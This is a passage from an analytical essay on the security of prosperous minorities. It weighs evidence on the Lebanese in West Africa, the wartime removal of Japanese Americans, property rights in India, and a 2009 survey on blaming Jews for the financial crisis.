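| Sierra Leone | 1,800 | Over 30,000 in the 1980s, before the civil war |
| Ghana | 600 | 3,000 in 2001, apparently without naturalised citizens |
| Nigeria | 450 | 1,895 in 1953; tens of thousands today, by loose estimates |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 243 | 80,000–100,000 in 2021 |

The figure of 80,000 to 100,000 comes from *Newest Wave of Middle Eastern Emigration to Africa* (2021), a paper by the Polish research institute PISM. It gives no source, and the figure is almost the same as Bigo's estimate for 1986. Shipilov's *Political Influence of the Lebanese Diaspora in Côte d'Ivoire* (2018) cites much lower counts of 30,000 from the 2014 census and about 40,000 from Lebanon's foreign ministry, though both leave out many people who hold only Ivorian or French citizenship. Shipilov thinks 50,000 to 60,000 is realistic.

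People on both sides have reasons to distort the number of Lebanese. Lebanese residents try to make their community look small to avoid provoking hostility, while their opponents exaggerate its size. In 1986 French magazines claimed there were 200,000 to 300,000 Lebanese in Côte d'Ivoire. A customs official told Bigo that his colleagues had reached the higher figure by multiplying airport arrivals by four or five to allow for dependants, without subtracting the people who left.

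The figures for economic share are even less reliable, and many come from one interested party. *Stunning Figures On Lebanese Businesses In Cote-D'ivoire* (Hamoui, 2011) reports that Joseph Khoury, head of the Lebanese chamber of commerce in Abidjan, said in 2011 that the Lebanese owned 50 per cent of Ivorian industry and 99 per cent of the shopping malls. In My Lebanon My Home's *Linking Lebanon and the Ivory Coast*, he gives an overall share of 35 per cent in the same year. Another Lebanese organisation claims 40 per cent of the internal market. The chamber also says that Lebanese firms provide about 150,000 jobs, but an older scholarly estimate cited by Shipilov was 18,000 to 19,000 legally registered workers.

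PISM repeats a claim that the Lebanese control 80 per cent of the cocoa and coffee trade. But multinational companies export much of the country's cocoa, so the figure could at most apply to buying crops from farmers.

Official registers are better evidence, though they cover less. In 1955 the Nigerian politician Samuel Akintola told parliament that Syrians and Lebanese were taking over what was left of Lagos. The colonial government's Chief Secretary replied that all foreigners together held 138.5 of the city's 17,240 acres, or 0.8 per cent. The Chief Secretary was defending his own immigration policy, and a few acres on the main shopping streets could be worth more than a suburb, but Akintola had no comparable figures. In Ghana, the investment office recorded 93 new Lebanese companies between 1994 and 2001, with a combined cost of about $66 million. Only five foreign nationalities had more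 projects, and all five came from far larger countries.

The Lebanese therefore meet the standard for "prosperous" by business ownership. No survey gives their median income. It is probably well above the national average in each country, although many who came after 1960 work for the older families and own little.

### Riots and looting

The worst attack of the colonial period took place in Sierra Leone in 1919. Rice had become expensive, and the Creoles of Freetown, who descend largely from freed slaves, blamed Lebanese dealers. Lebanese traders had also recently taken the rice and kola-nut trades from Creole merchants. Crowds looted Lebanese shops in Freetown and inland towns, and the British took the Lebanese into protective custody. This was mass violence on the five-step scale, and it closely fits Bonacich's account because both customers and business rivals had a grievance.

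In 1948, just after a boycott over high prices ended in the Gold Coast, police shot dead several ex-servicemen at a march in Accra. Rioters then attacked foreign-owned shops. Winder quotes the political scientist David Apter as saying that Syrian and Lebanese shopkeepers "bore the brunt of much of the rioting".

Colonial Nigeria had no similar riots, although Nigerians made the same complaints. Misra, in *Public Reaction to the Lebanese Presence in Nigeria During the Colonial Period*, gives four reasons. Lebanese traders in Kano met local people in a "friendship committee" and acted on what they heard. They had the support of the Emir of Kano and several politicians. The British blocked an inquiry into Lebanese business because it would also have exposed European firms. Misra also credits the patience of Nigerians. He does not test these reasons against the colonies that had riots, such as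 Sierra Leone, where the Lebanese also had British protection in 1919. Nigeria also had only about 1,800 Lebanese in a population of some 30 million.

After independence, most attacks on the Lebanese came during a wider crisis. When soldiers overthrew Ghana's first president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966, crowds attacked the Mattouk family's house and vandalised a factory whose Lebanese owner was a Ghanaian citizen. In Côte d'Ivoire, looters robbed Lebanese businesses in 2004, during riots aimed mainly at the French, and again in 2011, at the end of the civil conflict. PISM also lists looting in Senegal in 1989, but the main victims there were Mauritanian shopkeepers. Crowds killed dozens of them, and tens of thousands of Mauritanians had to leave the country, while the Lebanese, who were richer, suffered much less.

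Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, was far more destructive. L'Orient Today's *Lebanese diaspora in Africa* includes an interview with a woman whose family owned diamond mines and restaurants there. As a child, she ran past bodies in the street while her father told her not to look down. The family later learned that an explosive had hit their house and that other Lebanese had lost their businesses or been kidnapped. The article dates her escape to the coup of May 1997, but she remembers the shooting starting during Ramadan, which did not fall in May that year, so the rebel attack on Freetown in January 1999 fits better. Rebels and soldiers also killed, mutilated and robbed many thousands of black Sierra Leoneans, so the war was not an attack on the Lebanese in particular.

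### Citizenship by descent

British officials had treated the Lebanese as temporary residents long before African governments did. In 1949 the Gold Coast government said it had long aimed to prevent non-Africans from settling. According to a 1952 report on Sierra Leone, "non-natives" had no right to settle permanently in the Protectorate, which covered most of the country. Akyeampong thinks the new states inherited this view and reinforced it with pan-African ideas that identified Africa with black people.

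Sierra Leone went furthest, by restricting citizenship by race. At independence in 1961, a person born there could be a citizen by birth if a parent or grandparent had also been born there. In 1962 parliament limited this right to people of "negro African descent". John Akar, the broadcaster who composed the national anthem, lost his citizenship by birth because his father was Lebanese, although his mother was Sierra Leonean. He sued, and in 1969 the Privy Council in London, then the country's highest court, ruled in his favour. Sierra Leone ended appeals to London when it became a republic in 1971, and its Citizenship Act of 1973 restored the racial rule.

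*The complexities of citizenship among Lebanese immigrants in Sierra Leone* (Beydoun, 2013) finds that Sierra Leone's laws of 1976, 1991 and 2006 kept non-black residents from citizenship by birth. They could only naturalise, and the laws barred naturalised citizens from full participation in politics. People without African ancestry have also had to live in the country for fifteen years before applying, compared with eight for those with it. Liberia is stricter, since its constitution limits citizenship to people who are "Negroes or of Negro descent" and allows only citizens to own land.

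The other countries had no such explicit bar, but citizenship was often hard to get or keep. Ghana let Lebanese residents naturalise from 1957, and many did so to protect their businesses. In 1979 a military government stripped dozens of them of citizenship by decree. Many were able to stay after legal petitions, but the decree was still in force in 2006. That year an official told Akyeampong that no foreigner had naturalised since 1993.

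Nigeria's independence constitution allowed Lebanese residents to naturalise. Senegal naturalised a number of its Lebanese residents in the 1960s but later pressed applicants to give up their Lebanese nationality. In Côte d'Ivoire, about 10 per cent of the Lebanese had become citizens by 2000, but other Ivorians still treated them as outsiders in politics.

### Reserved trades and forced sales

Governments have also restricted what the Lebanese may trade. In 1956 Nigeria's federal government listed eight kinds of business that it would normally close to new immigrants. A senior British official told Winder that the government had included six of them specifically to keep out Lebanese.

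In 1970, Kofi Busia's government passed Ghana's Business Promotion Act, which reserved businesses with a yearly turnover of 500,000 cedis or less for Ghanaians. Anis Halabi, who had started out selling ammunition and materials for hunting guns in northern Ghana, responded by setting up a leather factory and later one for roofing sheets. His son trained as an engineer in Michigan and came back to help run the business. The law pushed families with enough capital into industry, while small shopkeepers who couldn't afford a factory had to sell, find a Ghanaian partner or leave.

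Nigeria's military government went further with its Enterprises Promotion Decree of 1972. It reserved 22 kinds of business entirely for Nigerians, including most retail trade, road haulage, bakeries and laundries, and gave foreign owners until March 1974 to sell. In another 33, foreigners could own only larger firms and had to sell at least 40 per cent of the shares to Nigerians. A second decree in 1977 lengthened the lists and required majority Nigerian ownership in many industries. The government repealed most of these limits in 1995.

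Some Lebanese owners became Nigerian citizens, and others transferred their firms on paper to Nigerians who let them continue as managers, a practice known as fronting. The decrees applied to all foreigners, and owners were paid for what they sold. But the first list consisted mostly of small and medium-sized businesses, which Lebanese and Indians were more likely than the British to own, and an owner who has to sell by a fixed date cannot expect a fair price. The decrees therefore went further than legal exclusion on the five-step scale.

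### Expulsions

Colonial governments deported few Lebanese traders. The yearly figures Winder reprints for French West Africa total 120 between 1910 and 1936. Bigo says Côte d'Ivoire alone expelled 61 between 1928 and 1938, surprisingly many for a colony with so few Lebanese.

In the 1930s French shopkeepers in Senegal, who could not compete with Lebanese prices, petitioned for mass expulsion. After the war Maurice Voisin, a failed trader turned newspaper publisher in Dakar, revived the campaign. In 1947 he wanted to limit the Lebanese to one for every ten French residents. He later accused them of supporting Arab nationalists against France. In October 1955 he ordered Lebanese shopkeepers to close for a "Day of Repentance" and pay for attacks on the French in Morocco. He planned to send out volunteers to note which shops stayed open. About fifteen taxis of supporters turned up, the police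 dispersed them, and no Lebanese shop closed.

The campaign failed partly because French diplomats feared that expulsions would damage opinion of France in Lebanon. Voisin also misjudged his African readers. In 1954 eleven leaders of the Lebu, who owned much of the land in Dakar, petitioned against his demand for stricter laws on leases. They said that the Lebanese lent them cash when they needed it and put up buildings that Lebu families would eventually inherit. Voisin spoke for a small group of Europeans who were losing business, so his campaign is poor evidence for theories about an angry majority.

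Ghana is a better test of Chua's theory. An elected government under Busia took office in September 1969, after more than three years of military rule. Two weeks later it withdrew the residence permit of Omar Captan, a cinema owner who had lived in the country for 35 years. Captan had let a friend, the opposition leader Komla Gbedemah, hold a party meeting at his house. The military government had approved Captan's application for citizenship, and he had paid the fee, but the new government rejected the application. He went to court, lost, and left in February 1970 at 60. He settled in Lagos to be near Ghana and died there the following year.

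In November 1969 the government issued the Aliens Compliance Order, which gave foreigners without residence permits two weeks to obtain them or leave. Most of those who left were poor migrants from Nigeria and other African countries, who numbered in the hundreds of thousands. According to Akyeampong, two thirds of Ghana's 12,000 Lebanese also left. He gives no source for the 12,000, and some of the Lebanese who left may have done so out of fear after the Captan case, not because they lacked permits. Still, an order that led most of a community to leave within a few months was at least a partial expulsion.

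A second wave came under Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer who seized power in June 1979. At his trial for an earlier coup attempt, the prosecutor had repeated Rawlings's complaint that Lebanese and Syrians were growing rich while Ghanaians went hungry, and the public gallery applauded. In less than four months, Rawlings's government deported 23 Lebanese, nationalised two large Lebanese business groups, Aschkar and Fattal, and issued the decree on citizenship.

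### How families stayed, and what it cost them

Many Lebanese relied on politicians for protection that citizenship did not give them. In Côte d'Ivoire, Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president from independence in 1960 until his death in 1993, welcomed foreign investors and neither expelled the Lebanese nor took their firms. From 1967 he dealt with them through an official union. It had only about 500 members, but its leaders answered to him for the behaviour of the whole community. When workers called a strike against Lebanese employers in 1990, the government got both sides to agree to a commission on the workers' demands, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Current situation with respect to the Lebanese*.

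Such protection lasted only as long as the politician held power. Captan had felt safe partly because Gbedemah was Nkrumah's finance minister. In Sierra Leone, Jamil Sahid Mohamed, the most powerful of the businessmen around Siaka Stevens, went into exile in 1987 after Stevens's successor linked him to a coup plot. In Côte d'Ivoire, President Laurent Gbagbo appointed two prominent Lebanese to his economic council in 2000 and relied on Lebanese businessmen to help finance his side of the civil war. After Gbagbo fell in 2011, his successor, Alassane Ouattara, had reason to distrust the Lebanese. Ouattara did not expel them or seize their firms, so a change of ruler does not always lead to reprisals.

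Many traders paid several patrons to avoid depending on one. Winder quotes an observer of French West Africa in the 1950s who wrote that the Lebanese treated gifts to parties and chiefs as overheads. Ghanaians have since complained to Akyeampong that Lebanese support for every party is insincere.

Families also prepared in case they had to leave. Beydoun describes Lebanese in Sierra Leone who hold several nationalities or have obtained passports through corrupt officials. Akyeampong reports that Lebanese firms often invest in two or three neighbouring countries so that the owners can live in any of them. Because whole villages and extended families had migrated together, a trader in trouble usually had relatives in a neighbouring country. Lebanese traders from Ghana, Guinea and Mali opened branches in Côte d'Ivoire after independence and made it the centre of their operations.

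Some wealth moved as cash. When Hussein Hijazi's family left Côte d'Ivoire in 2002, soldiers who were friends of his father drove them to the airport. Hijazi, then 13, thinks his Spider-Man backpack held more than $20,000 under the socks and T-shirts. His parents, like many Lebanese, had kept their savings in a closet because they could not rely on the banks.

These precautions helped people survive a crisis, but it is harder to establish whether the threat of departure also discouraged governments from attacking them. People who left could not take their mines, factories and buildings with them. The Hijazis had to start again in Beirut, and Hijazi is now an architect in Dubai. In 2023 Nadia Youssef fled a coup in Niger with her husband and three-year-old daughter. They paid a driver to take them to Côte d'Ivoire, which took more than 30 hours, and then bought their own flights to Beirut.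 Months later they were running out of savings and looking for work with relatives in Nigeria.

The same habits also made the Lebanese look disloyal. They married within the community, partly to keep businesses in the family, and educated many of their children abroad. Ghanaians told Akyeampong that this made the Lebanese aloof. This fits the cycle of hostility and separateness that Bonacich describes.

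The Lebanese also gave up a voice in politics. Gabby Mattouk, a fourth-generation Lebanese-Ghanaian, says that even lifelong friends tell him in political discussions, "This is not your country". Some Lebanese encouraged him to run for parliament in 2004, but others feared the attention, and he did not stand. A few rich men made political choices that damaged the reputation of everyone else. Shipilov describes deals in rice and petroleum between Lebanese businessmen and Charles Taylor, the Liberian president later convicted of war crimes.

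### Migration, sanctions and citizenship since 2019

When Lebanon's banks began to fail in 2019, people again left for West Africa to escape. Young people who could not get visas for Europe or the Gulf could often enter Côte d'Ivoire with a letter from a relative. The war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Shia party and militia, then displaced about a million people in the autumn of 2024. It did the most damage in southern Lebanon, where most West African Lebanese families come from. It is uncertain how many of the displaced went to West Africa.

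The connection with Hezbollah has made it harder for some Lebanese to move money. In 2013 the US Treasury sanctioned four men in Senegal, Sierra Leone, Gambia and Côte d'Ivoire whom it accused of raising funds or recruiting for the group. In October 2024 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, put both Lebanon and Côte d'Ivoire on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The European Union added both to its high-risk list in 2025. Neither list mentions the Lebanese of Abidjan, but banks now have to look more closely at transfers between the two countries, which many families depend on.

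Recent changes in citizenship have mostly benefited people of African ancestry. In 2024 Benin passed a law offering citizenship to descendants of enslaved Africans, and Ghana granted citizenship to 524 people, most of them black Americans. A Lebanese family that has lived in Accra for four generations may find it harder to become Ghanaian than a recently arrived American.

Second passports also carry a political risk. In April 2025 an Ivorian court removed Tidjane Thiam, a leading opposition candidate for president, from the electoral roll because he had taken French nationality in 1987. Many Lebanese-Ivorians also hold a French passport, though Thiam is not Lebanese and the ruling did not affect anyone's property.

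### Is "secure" the right word?

The table applies the five-step scale to the five main countries from the year each became independent.

| Country | Since | Most serious harm | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 1960 | Isolated looting | Yes |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1960 | Looting in 2004 and 2011 | Yes until 2004, then doubtful |
| Nigeria | 1960 | Forced sale of businesses in the 1970s | Doubtful |
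| Sierra Leone | 1961 | Looting and kidnapping in the civil war | Doubtful |
| Ghana | 1957 | Partial expulsion in 1969, targeted seizure in 1979 | No |

The three doubtful verdicts depend on whether to count harm that wasn't aimed specifically at the Lebanese. In Côte d'Ivoire, the crowds of 2004 mainly targeted the French, and looters in 2011 robbed people of every origin. In Nigeria, the law covered all foreigners, although it affected Lebanese and Indian shopkeepers more than most. In Sierra Leone, almost everyone suffered. All three countries could be called secure if only deliberate attacks on the Lebanese count, but the Lebanese were no safer because other people were harmed too.

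People who praise the region's tolerance seldom mention Guinea and Liberia. Guinea's socialist government took over most of the import and wholesale trade after 1958, and many Lebanese merchants left. In Liberia, Lebanese merchants lived through two civil wars between 1989 and 2003 while still barred from citizenship and land ownership. Neither country's record is reassuring, though the harm was again general rather than aimed at the Lebanese.

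Chua's theory fits the Lebanese case fairly well. Ghana acted against the Lebanese within months of a free election. In Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone, they had their best years under rulers who allowed little or no opposition. Senegal is the main evidence against the theory. The country has had competitive elections for decades, and opposition candidates took power in 2000, 2012 and 2024, yet no government has expelled the Lebanese or seized their businesses.

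That the Lebanese have remained in West Africa also makes each country look safer than it was. A family that left Accra in 1969 and prospered in Abidjan counts as a success for the region, despite being a loss in Ghana's record. The region's Lebanese population could therefore keep growing while governments or wars ruined one local community after another, as long as the communities were not all ruined at once.

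## Whether the rule of law explains their security

The rule of law combines three requirements that do not always go together. Legality means the state may take property only under a valid law. Equality means the law must treat every group alike. Enforcement means independent courts can hold the government to both. The three communities had each of these protections to different degrees.

| Community | Legality | Equality | Enforcement |
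|---|---|---|---|
| Parsis in India since 1950 | Yes | Yes | Usually, but Parliament could amend the constitution after losing a case |
| American Jews since 1945 | Yes | Yes in federal law, though courts enforced private covenants until 1948 | Yes |
| Lebanese in West Africa since independence | Mostly, but military rulers made law by decree | Seldom, because of descent-based citizenship and reserved trades | Seldom |

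Legality alone offers little protection, because a government that wants a minority's property can usually pass a law or issue a decree to take it. Even Amin took over the assets of Uganda's Asians by decree. Equality before the law and enforcement matter more, but both failed in the United States during the Second World War.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed military commanders to exclude anyone from areas they chose. General John DeWitt, who commanded the West Coast, used it against everyone of Japanese ancestry. The army removed about 112,000 people, roughly 70,000 of them American citizens, and sent most of them to guarded barracks inland. It held no loyalty hearings first. *Personal Justice Denied* (1983), the report of the government's Commission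 on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, states that the government ordered no mass removal of Americans of German or Italian descent.

Japanese Americans on the coast were successful but not very rich. The National Park Service's *Economic Loss*, a chapter of the same inquiry's findings, values their 6,118 farms at $72.6 million in 1940. An acre of their farmland was worth about seven times the regional average because they grew fruit and vegetables intensively. But their farms were small, so the average one was worth about as much as other farms on the coast. Japanese Americans also had $16 million of Los Angeles County's $25 million yearly flower trade and ran two hundred hotels in Seattle. Their case therefore tests how well courts protect an unpopular minority that is not rich but has property worth taking.

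Owners often had only weeks to sell. One sold a 45-room hotel for $2,500, and the buyer could pay only $500 at first. A family that bred goldfish gave the fish away because nobody would buy them. Officials told farmers to keep tending their crops and warned that neglect would count as sabotage. Jack Fujimoto's parents had to leave an abundant crop of cucumbers and berries with a caretaker, who profited from it and never contacted them. About 11 per cent of Japanese-run farms passed to people of other origins.

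Nobody knows the total loss. Writers long cited a figure of $400 million from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, but the Federal Reserve could find no basis for it in its records. A study of Los Angeles soon after the war found a median loss of $1,000 in property and $2,500 in income per adult. Economic research for the commission estimated that the government had still not repaid $41–206 million in property losses and $108–164 million in income losses, in 1945 dollars. These ranges are wide partly because the tax authorities had destroyed most of the evacuees' 1939–1942 returns.

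This was a targeted seizure on the five-step scale. The state forced one group to sell or abandon its property and let others profit, though it did not take most of the property for itself. It was not an expulsion, because the government kept the group's members inside the country.

### What the courts failed to do

Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, stayed in his home town of San Leandro after the army ordered him out, and a federal court convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black wrote that courts must apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to laws that restrict a single racial group, but he accepted the army's claim that it could not separate the disloyal from the loyal in time. He ruled only on the order to leave, not on detention in the camps.

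The Court stated a demanding test but did not apply it. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in his dissent that no court had taken evidence on whether the removal was necessary, so the majority had to rely on DeWitt's unsworn statement. Another dissenter, Frank Murphy, doubted that time had been short, since the last people left almost eleven months after Pearl Harbor. British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents one by one in six months and interned only 2,000.

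Murphy thought that people with racial and economic prejudices had pushed for the removal. He quoted an official of a vegetable growers' association in Salinas, California, who admitted that white growers wanted the Japanese gone "for selfish reasons" and complained that the Japanese undersold white farmers. Bonacich describes this kind of hostility from business rivals. But the growers did not make the decision, and DeWitt's statements suggest that he sincerely regarded all people of Japanese descent as dangerous.

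The Court did help some of those in the camps. On the day of the Korematsu ruling, it decided that the government could not keep detaining Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty nobody disputed. The justices ruled on the ground that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such detention, and avoided the question of equality. The ruling also came late. By the spring of 1943, the War Department's leaders had concluded that military needs no longer justified the exclusion, but the government did not end it until after the presidential election of November 1944.

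Jackson would have overturned the conviction, but he did not think courts could restrain an army in wartime. He expected the public's political judgement to be the main restraint. He worried more that a ruling in the army's favour would remain "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to use.

The ruling also bears on the safety of American Jews, who lived under the same constitution and judges when hostility to them was at its peak. The Supreme Court might not have stopped a president who acted against them on grounds of military necessity, so their security in those years depended partly on no president trying to do so.

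### Compensation in 1948 and 1988

Congress, more than the courts, repaired some of the damage. In 1948 it passed a law that let people claim for lost property, but not for lost earnings or their time in the camps. They filed 26,568 claims totaling $148 million, and the government paid about $37 million, or a quarter. At first officials examined every claim in detail and settled only 232 in two years. In 1951 Congress allowed quick settlements, but only for three quarters of a claim's value or $2,500, whichever was less. Many people who had just left the camps needed the money and accepted.

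In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because government lawyers had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court. Former inmates sued for compensation, but the courts dismissed their case because they had sued too late. Congress then passed the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, which contained a formal apology and gave $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people were paid, but the families of those who had died before the act became law received no money.

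In 2018 Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Korematsu ruling had been wrong from the day the Court issued it. In that 2018 decision, the Court upheld President Donald Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, again deferring to the president on national security.

### India's weak right to property

In India, by contrast, the Parsis kept their property while the constitutional right to it grew weaker. The constitution of 1950 required compensation when the state took property, but the law could set the amount. Allen recounts in *The Revival of the Right to Property in India* that Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru expected judges to intervene only in cases of gross abuse. The judges instead insisted on full compensation, and Parliament repeatedly amended the constitution to overrule them.

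The first amendment, in 1951, created a list called the Ninth Schedule. Once Parliament placed a law on it, owners could no longer challenge that law for breaching their fundamental rights. Later amendments stopped courts from judging whether compensation was adequate. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that Parliament could not take away fundamental rights. It retreated in 1973, ruling that Parliament could amend those rights as long as it did not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". A narrow majority thought the right to property was not part of that structure.

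In 1978 Parliament removed property from the fundamental rights. According to *The Constitution (Forty-Fourth Amendment)* (1978), it would become "only a legal right". The article that replaced the old guarantee requires only that nobody lose property except by authority of law. The law minister, Shanti Bhushan, argued that most Indians owned no property, so a right that benefited a small section of the people should not constrain their representatives. This is close to what Chua fears from a poor majority with votes, except that Bhushan was speaking of a class, not an ethnic group.

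Owners could lose a great deal under these rules. A 1976 law limited how much urban land a person could hold and capped compensation for any excess at 200,000 rupees, then about $25,000, however much the land was worth. When owners challenged the cap, Justice Krishna Iyer wrote that courts could not intervene unless the state paid "a farthing for a fortune".

Article 14 of the constitution still guaranteed equality before the law, and courts had used it against seizures that compensated some owners on worse terms than others. In 1951, for example, the Patna High Court struck down the takeover of large estates in Bihar because it paid the biggest landlords at lower rates. Parliament soon reversed that result, so Article 14 was not a reliable defence for rich landowners. It would probably have been stronger against a law that took only Parsi mills, since the constitution also bans discrimination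 by religion, but no government has passed such a law to test this.

Allen thinks the 1978 repeal mattered less than it seemed, because the Supreme Court gradually rebuilt protection for property from other articles. In the mid-1990s it struck down part of a law on taking land, for the first time since the repeal. The 1978 amendment also required the state, if it takes the property of a minority-run school, to pay enough for the minority to keep its right to run schools.

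### Why general rules can protect a minority

A rule that lets the state take property from everyone can be safer for a minority than a generous property right with an exception that applies only to that minority. Suppose a minority owns ten of a country's hundred large mills. If the government proposes to take all hundred, the owners of the other ninety have strong reason to resist or demand compensation, and the minority benefits from whatever they win. If it proposes to take only the ten, the other owners lose nothing and may get the mills cheaply. General rules therefore give a minority powerful allies, even among people who dislike the minority.

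Something like this happened in India. Allen describes how upper-caste landowners and richer peasants blocked land redistribution from inside the Congress party and the state governments. Business leaders dominated the bodies that planned the economy after independence. By protecting their own property, these people also limited what the state took from Parsis. Rival businessmen also had little to gain from turning the public against the Parsis, because the state kept the airlines and banks it nationalised.

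The protection that general rules give a minority depends on the majority owning a good share of the same kind of property. In Burma, Indians and Chinese owned so much of the country's trade that the general takeover of private businesses in the 1960s fell heavily on them. Guinea's takeover of wholesale trade had a similar effect on Lebanese merchants. General rules are therefore least useful to the market-dominant minorities in Chua's theory. The Parsis benefited because their businesses were large but still a small part of the Indian economy.

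### Whether equal laws come before tolerance

Equal laws may also be a result of tolerance rather than a cause of security. A majority that accepts a minority tends to pass equal laws and to leave the minority alone. If so, a minority whose neighbours turn against it will soon lose its equal rights too. The Jews of Germany had been equal citizens since 1871, but after 1933 the government passed racial laws and German judges applied them.

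The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue in *Persecution and Toleration* (2019) that equal rules came first. In their account, as summarized in Coşgel's review essay *The State, Religion, and Freedom* (2020), medieval states were too weak to enforce one set of laws on everybody, so they relied on "identity rules", which depended on a person's religion or status. Rulers also needed the Church to make their power legitimate and gave it privileges in return. Religious minorities lived under "conditional toleration", which a ruler could withdraw.

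This arrangement broke down after 1500. The Reformation divided the Church and made its support less valuable, while new weapons made wars more expensive. To raise more money, rulers standardised taxes and laws, and these general rules gradually replaced the identity rules. Religious freedom became possible as a result, without rulers first having to become more broad-minded. Koyama (2021) points out in *The Institutional Foundations of Religious Freedom* that England and France readmitted Jews largely to increase trade.

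The best evidence for separating the effect of law from that of tolerance comes from cold growing seasons, which make food scarce regardless of what people already think of Jews. Johnson, Koyama and Robert Warren Anderson compared more than 900 European cities between 1100 and 1800 and found that Jews were more likely to be attacked or expelled after colder seasons, and that the effect was larger in weak states. If only attitudes mattered, the strength of the state should have made little difference.

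This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. People in stronger states may have been more tolerant. Persecution declined over the period, but farming and trade also improved, so bad weather did less harm to food supplies. The comparison also measures the strength of states better than the equality of their laws.

A strong state does not have to govern by equal rules. A critic in Cato Unbound (2019), an online magazine, asks why a state that effectively enforces identity rules should count as weak. In Coşgel's summary, the French crown taxed Jews more heavily as it grew stronger, and King Philip IV then seized their property and expelled them. The American government of 1942 was also strong enough to remove the West Coast's Japanese American population within months. Cato Unbound's *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019) objects that Johnson and Koyama mostly describe the shift to general rules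 without explaining it, and suggests that competition between rulers, churches and cities caused it.

Toleration can also exist without a wider system of liberty. In *Religious and Other Freedoms* (Cato Unbound, 2019), the political scientist James Robinson argues from African history that the two are not necessarily connected.

### What the comparison supports

Equal law does not seem to have been the original source of the Parsis' security in India, since the last large attack on them was in 1921, almost thirty years before the constitution guaranteed equality. American history fits better with the view that security began with equal law, since federal law gave Jews equal citizenship even during the hostility of the 1940s. In Senegal, the Lebanese have been secure without easy access to citizenship or full acceptance.

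A group can therefore be secure without equal law, and the removal of Japanese Americans shows that a constitution promising equal law does not guarantee security. Still, equality distinguishes the safer groups from the others better than legality or enforcement does. Parsis and American Jews had equal citizenship, but many Lebanese in Ghana and the older generation of Japanese Americans did not. Federal law barred Japanese immigrants from naturalising, and California barred them from owning farmland. Both the Ghanaian and American governments had treated these groups as foreign for years before acting against them.

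The comparison suggests that the rule of law contributes modestly to a minority's security. Equal rules make it harder for politicians to single out a minority in ordinary times, but they are much less reliable when a government claims an emergency and judges do not examine the claim. It is uncertain how much of the security comes from the law itself, because people without equal citizenship usually also lack votes and political allies.

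## Whether economic growth or hard-to-replace work explains their security

Laws and courts matter once somebody wants to take a minority's property. Two other explanations are about why a majority might not want to. Economic growth may make a minority's wealth easier to tolerate. Or the minority may do work that the majority needs and cannot easily replace, so the majority would lose more than it gained by attacking it.

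### What growth is supposed to do

Suppose a majority earns 90 a year and a rich minority earns 10. If the economy grows by 3 and the minority gets 2 of that, the majority gains 1. If the economy shrinks by 3 and the minority still gains 2, the majority loses 5. The minority's gain is the same in both cases, but it looks like the majority's loss only when the economy shrinks.

This reasoning assumes that people compare their income with what they used to earn. If they compare it with the minority's income instead, growth may not help, because the minority's share rises whether or not the economy grows. Chua's theory relies on this comparison with the minority, since she expects a backlash even where the majority is getting richer.

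The record of the three communities doesn't support the view that growth protects minorities. India's income per head grew by less than 2 per cent a year between 1950 and 1980, and nobody attacked the Parsis. Senegal was poorer per head in the mid-1990s than at independence, yet its Lebanese stayed secure. Uganda's economy, by contrast, grew for most of the decade before Amin expelled the country's Asians.

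If economic growth explains their security, hostility should also rise in a slump and fall in a boom. But in American polls, the belief that Jews had too much power became more common while unemployment fell from nearly a fifth of the workforce in 1938 to about 1 per cent in 1944. The belief also rose briefly in 1975, after both a recession and the oil crisis, so the polls cannot show which of the two caused it.

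### Blaming Jews for the financial crisis

The 2008 financial crisis provides a more direct test. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with Jewish founders, collapsed that September. In December the FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, a Jewish financier who had run a fraud of about $60 billion.

In February 2009 the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Yotam Margalit surveyed 2,768 American adults online. According to JTA, about 1,000 of them answered the question "How much to blame were the Jews for the financial crisis?" Malhotra and Margalit defended the survey in *Response by Malhotra and Margalit to their critics* (2009), and Malhotra added the full results in the discussion below it. The table gives these results in per cent.

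| Answer | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| A lot | 4.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| A moderate amount | 16.8 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| A little | 13.8 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Not at all | 61.6 | 64.9 | 56.0 |

Kristol (2009) reports in *Democrats, Republicans, and Jews* that 24.6 per cent of non-Jews chose at least "a moderate amount". The share was 32 per cent among Democrats and 18 per cent among Republicans. This gap remained after Malhotra and Margalit controlled for education, income, race, sex and region, though they do not claim that party membership caused it. According to the Jerusalem Post, the share was 18.3 per cent among people with a degree and 27.3 per cent among those without. People without degrees were more likely to lose their jobs in the slump, but they had also been more prejudiced before it.

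The figure of a quarter probably overstates the hostility. Four of the five answer options assigned some blame to Jews, and unsure respondents often choose an option near the middle. Only 7.8 per cent chose "a lot" or "a great deal". Malhotra and Margalit reply that anonymous online surveys encourage honest answers, and that fewer than 1 per cent of respondents refused the question. They regret not asking about any other ethnic group. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many respondents would have assigned "a moderate amount" of blame to almost any group they were asked about.

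The survey also included an experiment in which people read different versions of a report about Madoff. One version did not mention that he was Jewish, another described him as an American who gave to Jewish charities, and a third said he was Jewish. Israel National News reports that 10 per cent of the first group opposed tax cuts for big business, compared with 14 per cent of the second and over 17 per cent of the third. The version read did not affect Jewish respondents' answers, or opinions on tax breaks for the middle class and federal aid to the states.

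Malhotra and Margalit assigned the versions at random, so the mention of Madoff's religion probably caused the difference. The result suggests that some Americans connected Jews with big business and became less generous to business when reminded of Jews. However, the policy affected companies regardless of who owned them, so the experiment does not show support for measures against Jews.

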